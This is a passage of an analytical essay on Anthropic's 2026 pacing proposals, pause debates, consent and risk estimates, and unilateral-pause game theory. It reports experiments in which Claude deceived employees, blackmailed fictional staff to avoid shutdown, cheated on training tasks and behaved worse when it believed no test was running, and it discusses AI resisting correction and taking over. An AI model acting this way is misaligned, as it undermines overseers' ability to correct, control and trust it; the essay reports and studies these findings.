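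The mathematician Olle Häggström criticised the 14 days much more harshly. In September he had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He said Amodei's proposal was like slowing to 50 when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the takeoff of self-improvement and the dangerous point. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

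Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that the staff transfers were a real sacrifice, and a third said that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could settle the question by checking how Anthropic had earlier planned to use the computing power.

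If Amodei's account of the delay is accurate, Anthropic put off training a more capable model for a limited time, whatever its rivals did, which is close to a small unilateral pause. He announced the delay in the same essay where he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", so he seems to object only to a general or open-ended pause.

### If China carries on

Among authoritarian states, Amodei worries mostly about China. He estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped for two years and China did not, China would very probably take the lead.

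This is a good argument against a long national pause. It is much weaker against a pause by Anthropic alone, because OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of the Chinese developers, though stopping alone has other disadvantages. The argument doesn't apply to a verified pause that included China, because that would hold China back more reliably than racing would.

Amodei also weakens the argument himself when he says in the November essay that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, a point Mowshowitz notes with approval. A lead big enough to allow a slower pace is also big enough to allow a short pause.

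Lifland's proposed pause would also show China that America is serious about a deal. He thinks Amodei relies too much on what America can do alone. Lifland believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary anyway.

China might not agree. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the September campaign a "Cold War tactic". That reaction is understandable, since Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. In November, though, he could point to a new hotline between the US and China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is a much smaller step than allowing inspectors into data centres, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something.

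"Infeasible" therefore mostly means that nobody can yet verify a pause, and Anthropic has promised to help change that. The trillions of dollars Amodei mentioned in 2025 are a separate obstacle. They make any pause less likely, coordinated or not, but don't affect whether it would be a good thing. Feasibility also depends partly on what people like Amodei say. Leahy and Gabe argued in 2023 that people who feel constrained by the Overton window, the range of policies that people take seriously, are often the ones keeping it in place. The reaction to Amodei's September essay supports their argument. He asked for a slowdown on a Saturday, and by Monday two of his main competitors had responded favourably, at least in words.

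### What a pause would cost

Delay is personal for Amodei because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean a great many deaths that AI could have prevented. Unlike the worry about China, this is a reason to reject even a pause that every country joins.

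The argument that a pause would delay cures also applies to pacing. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, which would delay cures whether companies spent it training slowly or not training at all. He has evidently decided that the gain in safety is worth that delay, so he can't reject a pause of the same length for this reason alone. He can only object that a longer pause would delay cures more.

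How much a pause would delay AI's benefits also depends on what it stops. A halt to training would leave existing models in use, and Anthropic expects a lot from those. Favaro and Clark wrote that the world would still see major changes even if capabilities had stopped improving in June 2026. As people learned to use the models, a company of 100 could increasingly do the work of 1,000. In the first weeks of one project, a single model had found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, more than people could quickly patch. But curing most diseases may well need better models, so a pause would still postpone some of the benefits that matter most to Amodei.

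Some people fear that a pause would never end. The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this unlikely. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who won't let you put the fire out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. This is a good answer to the fear of a permanent ban, but people could still die waiting for a cure during a temporary pause. The benefits of AI seem to me a weak reason to reject a six-month pause, but a strong reason to reject one lasting several decades, unless the danger is very great.

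### Whether safe AI is within reach

Amodei's remaining objection to a pause is that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and grants only that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. Lifland doubts that within a year or two researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research.

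In the 2025 interview, Amodei scorned people who claim to have proved logically that nobody can make these systems safe. Few pause advocates need such a proof, because their case requires only that nobody yet knows how to make the systems safe. Anthropic conceded that in 2023.

The belief that safe AI is possible is a reason to oppose a permanent ban, but a much weaker reason to oppose a temporary pause, because if a solution exists, researchers could use the pause to look for it. Amodei's claim that a year or two could "greatly reduce the risk" implies that the risk at the present speed is large enough to be worth reducing. He and Lifland agree that more time would help, but they disagree about whether the amount needed is closer to two years or ten, and neither has a reliable way to measure it.

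### What to do with the time

Amodei questioned what anyone would have done with the extra time the 2023 letter called for. He wrote in September that studying 2023's weak models to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

He has a point about the research, but the letter's signatories also wanted time to write safety rules and appoint auditors. People could have started on both with weak models. Amodei now wants outside evaluators inside every frontier company and says more time for public debate is surely a good thing. Some of that work would be further along if the companies had begun it in 2023.

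In any case, this objection no longer applies. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers could keep studying them during a pause. He could reply that the next generation will teach them even more, but that will be true of every generation until one is too dangerous to study, so it can't justify continuing indefinitely. A better reply is that some safety methods have to be tested by training new models, which a complete halt would prevent. A pause that covers only models above the current frontier would allow much of this work.

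Hassabis's 2023 objection has held up better. If chips keep improving during a pause, companies may make up the lost time quickly when it ends, and more of them will be able to compete. This is an argument against any temporary pause that doesn't limit computing power, even one that China joins. It is less of a problem for proposals that limit computing power directly. Lifland, for example, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block individual models when they reach a dangerous level of capability.

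### The share offering

Other critics think Anthropic's warnings were good for business. A warning that Claude may soon be able to build its own successor is also a sign to investors that Claude is very good. The Miami Herald wrote that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". Fudan University noted that the June post appeared days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for its share offering, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

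*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published five days after the September essay, makes the most careful version of this criticism. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In Karpf's view, supervisors inside banks are effective only because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines.

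The charge of self-regulation is partly unfair. Amodei had called on governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies, and in November he said governments should be able to block dangerous models. Karpf's argument about who benefits is stronger. If all the companies slow down together, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei listed preserving "commercial advantage" among the attractions of coordinated pacing.

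The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive. Anthropic spent much of 2026 preparing to go public, so almost anything its leaders said that year would have come shortly before the offering. The delayed training run is also hard to explain as salesmanship. Amodei announced it eleven days after the shares began trading, too late to raise the offering price, and shareholders do not usually welcome news of a late model.

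How much Anthropic gave up by delaying will be clearer in January. Amodei said the delay would last "at least" six weeks, and gave better security and alignment as the reason. If Anthropic has not met its new standard by January, it will have to either delay further or start without meeting it, with shareholders watching and OpenAI and Google close behind.

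## If AI might kill everyone, should a company that says so stop building it?

Many people who object to Anthropic aren't thinking about China or about how long a pause would last. They have heard that the people building this technology think it might kill everyone, and they don't see how those people can go on building it. Written out as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. Anthropic's leaders think there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction.
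2. By building advanced AI, Anthropic exposes everyone else to that chance.
3. Nobody may expose other people to a substantial chance of death without their consent.
4. Hardly anyone has consented.
5. So Anthropic must stop building advanced AI, or at the very least do all it can to get everyone to stop.

The third premise needs the word "substantial", because every driver exposes strangers to a tiny chance of death and few people think driving is wrong. A company that pressed for a general halt but kept building until it got one would satisfy the weak form of the conclusion but not the strong form.

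### What Anthropic's leaders have said about the odds

Amodei gave his best-known estimate on stage in Washington on September 17, 2025. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Amodei said he hated the term but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports that he also gave a 75% chance that things go "really, really well".

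Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" was vaguer than VandeHei's question, which was about the destruction of humanity. It could mean extinction, but it could also mean a permanent dictatorship or an engineered plague that most people survive. It is natural to take his figure as the chance of humanity's destruction because that was what VandeHei had asked about.

He sounded more hopeful in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on AI's dangers, that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. He called misalignment a real risk but denied that it was inevitable "or even probable, from first principles".

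That September, Anthropic safety researcher Evan Hubinger put it much more bluntly. He warned publicly that the company believes AI "could kill all humans" within a decade, as The Information reported in *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. Many people took this for a blunder or a marketing trick before the share offering. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that famous people in AI had said similar things for years. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%.

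Hinton has also said that he personally thinks the risk is over 50%, in a 2024 remark that appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His figures differ so much that nobody should rely on the exact numbers. But the first premise is true, and the argument doesn't need exact numbers because it would be nearly as strong at 5% as at 25%.

The second is weaker than it looks. Amodei's 25% estimate was about the future of AI across every company and country. The risk wouldn't fall to zero if Anthropic closed, and Amodei thinks it would go up.

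### If somebody else would build it anyway

Amodei wrote in November that the idea behind Anthropic was to make AI less dangerous for the world than it would be without the company. On this view, the right test is to compare the danger if Anthropic builds AI with the danger if it doesn't, not to ask whether its models are dangerous. This report calls this the replacement argument because it assumes that somebody else would take Anthropic's place.

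Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner who wants Anthropic's capabilities researchers to stop work, doesn't think "someone else would do it" is an excuse. In a long forum dispute in 2025, he and others appealed to ordinary professional ethics, arguing that in any other field where failures kill people, engineers would not keep shipping a product if their chief executive gave it a double-digit chance of causing human extinction. Nor, they said, would engineers be allowed to go ahead in the hope of passing the hardest test on the first attempt.

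One person replied by asking what follows if an Anthropic employee thinks the chance of doom is 15% if Anthropic builds human-level AI and 30% if another company does. Somebody else pointed out that the benefit of Anthropic's existence is not simply the difference between those numbers, because Anthropic might not build it first, and if it does, that won't prevent other companies from building it too.

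It helps to work through an example. All of these numbers are invented:

- The chance of catastrophe is 15% if Anthropic is first to build AI more capable than people, and 30% if a rival is.
- If Anthropic keeps building, it has a one-in-three chance of being first.
- There is a 10% chance of a coordinated pause in time, whatever Anthropic does, and a pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 5%.
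- Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race any faster.

If Anthropic stops, the chance of catastrophe is (0.1 × 5%) + (0.9 × 30%), or 27.5%. If it builds, the risk without a pause is one-third of 15% plus two-thirds of 30%, or 25%, so the total risk is (0.1 × 5%) + (0.9 × 25%), or 23%. Building therefore lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile but much less than the 15-point gap between Anthropic and its rivals.

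The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. "Speed" is the risk Anthropic adds by making everybody go faster if there is no pause.

| Change to the example | Risk if Anthropic builds | Risk if Anthropic stops | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 27.5% | Build |
| Speed adds 3 points | 25.7% | 27.5% | Build |
| Speed adds 8 points | 30.2% | 27.5% | Stop |
| Speed adds 3 points, and Anthropic's own risk is 25% | 28.7% | 27.5% | Stop |
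| Stopping raises the chance of a pause to 30% | 23.0% | 22.5% | Stop |
| The risk is 85% if Anthropic is first and 90% if a rival is | 80.0% | 81.5% | Build |
| The same, and stopping raises the chance of a pause to 12% | 80.0% | 79.8% | Stop |

Speed matters a lot because, in the original example, 5 points of added risk are enough to cancel the benefit of Anthropic's caution. The race to the top works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic's influence reduced the risk at its rivals from 30% to 27%, the total risk with Anthropic building would drop from 23% to 21.2%.

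The last two rows explain much of the disagreement between Anthropic and MIRI. If a careful company halves the risk, stopping is better only if it raises the chance of a pause from 10% to about 28%, which is a lot to expect from one company stopping. If AI is nearly certain to be fatal whoever builds it, a rise of two percentage points is enough. People at MIRI can therefore agree with Anthropic about how the world would react if it stopped, and still conclude that it should.

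Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and it is hard to tell whether one company stopping alone would make a pause more likely. Alexander thinks the increase would be "infinitesimal", and that a company that stops loses the fallback of a joint pause with other safety-minded companies. The example also leaves out the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first, which Amodei would count as reasons to build.

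Another problem with the replacement argument is that every company can use it. OpenAI's leaders can equally believe that theirs is the 15% company and Anthropic is one of the rivals. A long-serving MIRI employee recalls a similar argument from OpenAI's early days. When MIRI had doubts about the company, people told them it was crucial to support Musk and Altman because Hassabis couldn't be trusted. Each new company may have been right about the one before it, but there are now more companies racing.

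Critics often ask why someone who is worried about AI would invest in it. One of Anthropic's early investors thinks these critics overestimate how much difference one person's money makes, but accepts that the criticism is fair if several investors reason the same way, because each is then in effect choosing for all of them. The same applies to AI companies. If "they'll do it anyway" is true of each company only because all the others are saying it, the companies have together created the situation they use to justify continuing.

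### Why better odds are not consent

If the first row of the table is right and Anthropic does reduce the risk, the replacement argument answers people who object to Anthropic because of the consequences. It doesn't answer someone who says Anthropic has no right to gamble with their life, because the third premise wasn't about the total amount of risk in the world.

In the same 2025 dispute, one critic said that if a company was killing them and their friends because it thought this better than leaving the killing to someone else, they would still ask it to stop. If several people are planning to murder Bob, that doesn't entitle you to try to murder him in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed. A defender of plans like Anthropic's answered that murder is a bad comparison, because someone you don't kill normally stays alive, whereas if you don't build AI, someone else may build it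 and everyone may die anyway.

That reply overlooks that the story about Bob already assumes other people are trying to kill him. A better reply is that Anthropic isn't trying to harm anyone. If its estimates are right, each person has a 23% chance of suffering a catastrophe instead of 27.5%, and almost anyone would choose the lower risk. Similarly, surgeons operate on unconscious patients because the patients would agree if they could.

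But unlike an unconscious person, the public can answer, so presumed consent isn't a good substitute for asking. People might well say no. They might not believe that Anthropic is the 15% company, or they might want a third option, such as nobody building it.

Some critics defend a firm rule on the practical grounds that people are bad at predicting the consequences of enormous gambles, especially gambles that make them rich, and so do better in the long run by refusing outright to join a race toward extinction. These critics say Anthropic's staff are as exposed to this problem as anyone has ever been, because they produce the estimates that justify the company and own shares in it. The defender replied that a rule should be judged by its results, and that this one would prohibit even a plan that reduced the risk, such as gaining influence at the frontier and using it to get good laws. The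 defender added that people suspend ordinary prohibitions in extreme conditions. Allied soldiers were right to kill in the Second World War, for example, and few people want a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

The examples of soldiers and nuclear deterrents help Anthropic less than they seem to, because governments control both and at least sometimes answer to voters, whereas Anthropic set itself up as a private company. A decision by their governments is probably the closest eight billion people can come to giving consent. PauseAI takes this need for consent seriously by demanding democratic control, which a technical breakthrough alone wouldn't provide.

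Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. If Congress passed such a law and then allowed Anthropic to train its next model, the objection that people haven't consented to the risk would be much weaker for Americans. It would be about as strong as before for everyone else, who would bear the same risk without a vote.

### The duty to change the circumstances

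MIRI's president, Soares, published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) on November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, and whether being paid billions of dollars changes the answer. He says he has no confident answer, and he stops short of calling the company's work immoral.

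He is confident, however, that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence takes on an even greater responsibility to do everything they can to "change the circumstances" that made building it seem necessary. This is the weaker conclusion of the argument at the start, and it's harder to reject because it accepts the replacement argument. If Anthropic builds superintelligence only because others would, it should badly want the others to stop.

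Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to pause, and Amodei has asked for binding limits on the whole industry. An ordinary company wouldn't do that, but it is far less than the "everything in your power" in Soares's principle. That standard has no obvious limit, though. It might include using all of the company's political influence to push for a treaty, or shutting down in public to show that the danger is real.

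Amodei's own position creates a bigger difficulty for Anthropic. He calls pausing "undesirable" as well as infeasible. Someone who says they can't stop AI development is more convincing if they would stop it given the chance, and Amodei apparently wouldn't, at least not for long. The replacement argument could excuse a reluctant builder, but Amodei isn't altogether reluctant, so his defence rests partly on the benefits of AI and on his belief that careful companies can build it safely.

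### Whether anyone knows how to build it safely

Yudkowsky and Soares think no company is careful enough, because nobody has the necessary knowledge. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is roughly as follows. Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it does well on their tasks, rather than by writing goals into it. The system ends up with drives that produce good results in training, which may not be the ones its developers wanted. If it becomes much more capable than people and its goals differ even slightly from its developers' goals, it will have reasons to gain power and prevent anyone from correcting it. Developers can't safely practise on a system that could defeat them, so they have to get it right the first time.

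Amodei accepts a surprising amount of this. He also says that training is more like "growing" something than building it, and his January essay lists disturbing results from Anthropic's own experiments:

- When training data suggested to Claude that Anthropic was evil, Claude deceived the company's employees and worked against them.
- In a test where it was going to be shut down, Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Other companies' models often did the same.
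- Researchers told Claude not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it concluded that it was a "bad person" and began to behave destructively in other ways.

Anthropic solved the last problem by reversing the instruction and inviting Claude to cheat, so that cheating no longer meant Claude was bad. This shows why Amodei is hopeful, since researchers saw something strange, worked out the cause and fixed it. It also shows what worries his critics, because nobody would have guessed the problem or the fix from theory.

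Amodei thinks the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof that AI will seek power. In his view, models pick up a range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and later training selects among these, rather than producing a model that pursues a single goal with perfect logic. He thinks the danger is far from certain but still real, because a model could turn out paranoid or violent, or decide from something it had read that humanity deserved to die.

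*What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Shapira's interview with Harlan Stewart of MIRI, treats the claim that doom is "inevitable" as a straw man of Amodei's critics. Amodei's mistake is partly understandable, given that Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But the moral argument for stopping doesn't require doom to be inevitable, and refuting people who are certain of disaster doesn't refute people who think it has a one-in-four chance.

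Amodei's most important concession is that hidden flaws of this kind are particularly likely to appear as AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including deceiving people. He adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, could recognise some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal state to make it believe nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. Finding and fixing flaws one at a time would therefore be least reliable when a mistake would be most serious. This is quite close to Yudkowsky and Soares's point about having only one chance.

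Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, agreed with the essay's central message that AI poses huge risks and humanity may handle them badly. But he said the essay strongly implied that Anthropic "has this covered", and would not be imposing an unreasonable risk if it went ahead with a small lead. He puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at around 40%. Even if Anthropic had a three-month lead, which he considers optimistic, he thinks the chance would be about 20%. He expects two or three years, well spent, would reduce it substantially further. He also thinks many of Anthropic's own safety staff would deny that the company has the problem covered.

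Not everybody read the essay that way. One reader replied that the essay hardly discusses what difference a three-month lead would make. Another pointed out that it calls for legislation, which would be odd if Amodei thought his company could manage alone, but agreed that it makes the danger from Anthropic's own models look small. The second reader seems about right. Amodei writes as if the main problem were other people being less careful, though he doesn't claim that the world is safe in Anthropic's hands. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, broadly sided with Greenblatt and took the essay as a commitment to keep racing.

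Amodei thinks the "right choices" can make the risks very small, but other companies and governments have to make some of those choices, so his claim is compatible with a large risk on the present course. He doesn't say how small the risks would be, or how he would know. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that if Anthropic used its likely lead carefully, there would still be a one-in-five chance of disaster. The lead could well be shorter than the three months he assumes. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spend on alignment at the critical point. CA23 allows that the strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but that is a doubtful assumption.

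### Five per cent or fifteen

Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, tries to find exactly where the disagreement lies in *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*. Unlike most of Anthropic's critics, he thinks its leaders are reasonably sincere. He thinks they believe that aligning superintelligence is probably not very hard, so they worry more about who misuses it. Arnold thinks there's at least a 60% chance that alignment is very hard, meaning that it involves deep questions people have failed to settle for thousands of years. Solving those might take 10 to 30 years of thinking, and adding researchers or computers wouldn't speed this up much.

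Arnold discussed this with Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee. They agreed it would matter a great deal if there was a 15% chance that safe superintelligence requires a pause of at least ten years. Arnold thought that even at 15%, racing as Anthropic does would be crazy. But Hatfield-Dodds put the chance at about 5%, and Arnold admitted that at 5% he wouldn't be sure how to weigh it against the danger of misuse. He was delighted to find such a clear disagreement.

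Greenblatt replied that his own number was also about 5%, but that even 50% would hardly change what he thought people should do. He guessed that a well-run one-year pause would reduce the risk from 40% to 20%. Since a one-year pause is far easier to get than a 20-year one, he thought people should try for it, even if there's a good chance that it won't be enough. Arnold conceded that his own reasoning, as stated, wasn't very persuasive.

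Greenblatt makes a strong point, but it supports a different policy from Anthropic's. Someone who believes that a year's pause would halve a 40% risk should try to get that year, and Amodei's first 14-day wait and six-week delay are far shorter. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's leaders put the risk of misalignment at only about a fifth of his own estimate. If so, they mainly disagree with their critics about whether misalignment is the biggest danger, rather than about how long a pause would have to last.

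Anthropic could answer that it doesn't have to settle this now, because its present models can't kill everyone and Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks releasing a new model is already wrong. But the company would still have to recognise when to stop. One sceptic in Arnold's discussion expected the decision to depend on employees' intuitions, since no existing test can show that a model is safe. For example, a model that puts a security hole into a program may have done it on purpose or by mistake. The people judging the evidence also own shares in the company, which a pause of several months might ruin.

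Mowshowitz thinks one's opinion of Anthropic should depend largely on how hard the problems are. He calls the company great if they are difficult but its methods can solve them, and thinks things look grim for everyone if they are much harder than that. Nobody has shown which is true. For the moral argument, that uncertainty is a reason for caution, because the people who say the problem is probably manageable are asking everyone else to bear the consequences if they are wrong.

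### Have they been honest about it?

Someone could think Anthropic is right to build AI and still complain that it doesn't tell the public plainly how dangerous AI might be. People also can't consent to a risk that nobody has explained to them.

Soares makes this complaint about a September 2026 CNN interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon denied this almost immediately. Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

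That is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2025. A 25% chance of things going really, really badly is high, and nothing that happened in between should have reassured him much. He gave the interview the same month he warned about rogue swarms. He may have meant that the risk is low if people take the right precautions, as he usually says in his essays. But Cooper's question had a short, true answer, which Hubinger had just given.

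A MIRI employee has made a broader version of the complaint, saying that Amodei gave his 25% figure only because an interviewer asked, that most people have no idea what "really, really badly" refers to, and that Anthropic has never put a warning on its front page. Amodei has also told lawmakers that it may be best to approach long-term risks indirectly, through more immediate ones. He called the long-term risks "abstract and distant," which is a strange way to describe something he expects within a few years.

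However, the January essay discusses at length how AI might exterminate humanity, and Amodei published it under his own name while preparing to sell shares. Few chief executives have written anything like it about their own product. He also explained his restraint by saying that sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024 produced a political backlash, and that he thinks demands for extreme action without strong evidence will produce another. That's a reasonable argument about how to campaign, but it doesn't justify dodging a direct question.

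*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the September 9 post in which Coxon announced his resignation. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said directly that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post had 169 million views within about a week.

The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". This seems a little unfair to someone with three years' experience across the two companies, though six weeks isn't long to learn how Anthropic makes its decisions. The post's impact didn't come from inside information, however. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same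 thing. He thinks the audience's size and the political mood made the difference this time. If so, most of those readers may have been learning for the first time what Anthropic's leaders had believed for years. That would support the charge that the company hadn't made itself clear.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do about it, though Coxon had at least left Anthropic himself. Other people with similar worries have joined the company. Joe Carlsmith, who has written extensively about the danger of power-seeking AI, explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he left a charitable funder to help design Claude's character. The replacement argument also applies on a small scale to an employee who leaves, because Anthropic can hire somebody else, who may worry less.

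## What would happen if Anthropic stopped on its own?

If Anthropic stopped training new models, OpenAI and Google would keep training theirs, at least for a while. What they did next would matter to the strategic argument for stopping, but not to the moral argument against building AI. If they stopped too, Anthropic would have gained the world far more time than it can with its own short delays. If they didn't, the companies left at the frontier would be ones that Anthropic considers less careful. Several writers debated this in the autumn of 2026, and the most useful idea they produced was a way of stopping that would lose much less if nobody followed.

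### Alexander's fallback

Scott Alexander began the debate on October 31 with *Against SURA*. Under SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), companies should stop regardless of what their rivals do, their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and a country should restrict AI even if it expects China to race on. Alexander complains that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

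He isn't against pausing. As Mowshowitz summarises the post, Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, which means working for a global pause, and Plan C, which is everything else. He thinks Plan A is best and that people should try for it, but that it will probably fail, so many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where Plan C worked. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, later set out the steps of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026):

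1. The companies that take alignment seriously race, and get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. If only one such company is in front, it pauses alone.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI system safe.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

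People call the middle steps "spending" or "burning" the lead, which a company can do only once. Supporters of Plan C want to save the lead for the end because researchers could then study models much more like the dangerous ones, and those models could do much of the research.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sided with Alexander two days later. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that a company can afford expensive precautions only if it is ahead of its rivals and has some market power. If the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks afterwards. Decker thinks AI has no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years, partly because it would need robots to keep its own machinery running. He expects people to look back on a pause over today's models as they now look back on OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold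 GPT-2 for fear of misuse. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post. Decker says his views are independent.)

The three-year forecast matters a lot because saving the lead is a mistake if the dangerous moment comes sooner than the company expects. Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that lasts until then would never end. That is a fair objection to an open-ended pause, but it is a problem for Plan C too. A company using its lead for research couldn't tell when it had done enough, so it would release its system because time had run out.

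Alexander's main complaint is that SURA would wreck Plan C by persuading the most safety-minded people and companies to leave the frontier. In his November 2 reply, Mowshowitz agreed that a global pause may well fail and that somebody should prepare for that, and he called this Alexander's strongest point. But he didn't think every person or group had to prepare for both outcomes, and he expected moderate versions of SURA to help even Plan C. He also thinks resigning in public obviously works. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September is some evidence for this. It reached an enormous audience, and Amodei published his call for a slower pace three days later, though he gave other reasons for writing it.

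### A pause with a way back

Geoffrey Irving replied on November 3 that Alexander had argued against the weakest kind of unilateral pause. He proposed that a company stop first, move its staff to alignment and product work, and start again if nobody followed. The company could stop only its frontier training runs, or also the small experiments that lead to better models. It would offer to adapt its definition of a pause so that others could join.

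Alexander had assumed that it's easier to get a company to promise "we'll stop if they stop" than to get it to stop. This seems obvious, because the promise asks for less. Irving thinks it is wrong, because companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. It helps to spell out what Anthropic would have to do to keep such a promise:

- agree with its rivals on a definition of a pause that fits several companies with differently organised research teams
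- decide which rivals have to stop before the promise takes effect
- judge from incomplete evidence whether they really have stopped, and whether they believe that Anthropic will
- act on that judgement, at great expense, while some of its own executives argue that the evidence is unclear.

To pause first, Anthropic only has to give instructions to its own staff.

Under Irving's plan, Anthropic would still have to make the difficult judgement later about whether enough rivals had followed, but mistakes would do less harm. If the evidence were unclear, Anthropic would go back to training after losing some of its lead, whereas under a conditional promise nobody would ever stop.

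A weakness of the plan is that rivals who know Anthropic will soon resume can simply wait. A short pause is less convincing than stopping for good because Anthropic gives up less. If Anthropic resumed after two months because nobody had joined, people might also take its next warning less seriously.

### When stopping brings others along

If Anthropic paused, whether a rival paused too would depend on what the rival wants. The table below rates the possible outcomes for Anthropic and one rival when each can pause or continue. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means the company likes that outcome more. The "worried" rival fears AI enough to like a joint pause best, while the "ambitious" rival would most like to be the only one still training.

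| Anthropic | Rival | Anthropic's payoff | Worried rival's payoff | Ambitious rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Pauses | Continues | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Continues | Pauses | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continues | Continues | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The worried rival does whatever Anthropic does. If Anthropic continues, the rival gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing alone. If Anthropic has stopped, the rival gets 4 by joining it and 3 by racing ahead. Two worried companies can therefore race indefinitely because neither dares to stop first, even though both would prefer to stop together and each would follow if the other stopped.

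The ambitious rival gets more by continuing in both cases. If Anthropic stops, it hands over the lead and gets nothing in return.

Anthropic doesn't know which kind of rival it has. With these numbers, stopping permanently is worth the gamble if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival is worried. The rival doesn't know what Anthropic wants either, and a pause is better evidence of that than an essay. Any company can say it wants everyone to slow down, even one that hopes to keep going while its rivals slow down. Stopping costs money, so an insincere company is much less likely to do it, which makes a pause what economists call a costly signal.

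A halt by Anthropic would work as a signal only if rivals could see it. One participant in the 2023 debate on pausing wrote that a halt by a single company "is not credible without assurances" and favours the least responsible developers, in a passage that came up in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*. Credibility is less of a problem now, since Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm from inside the company that the training runs had stopped.

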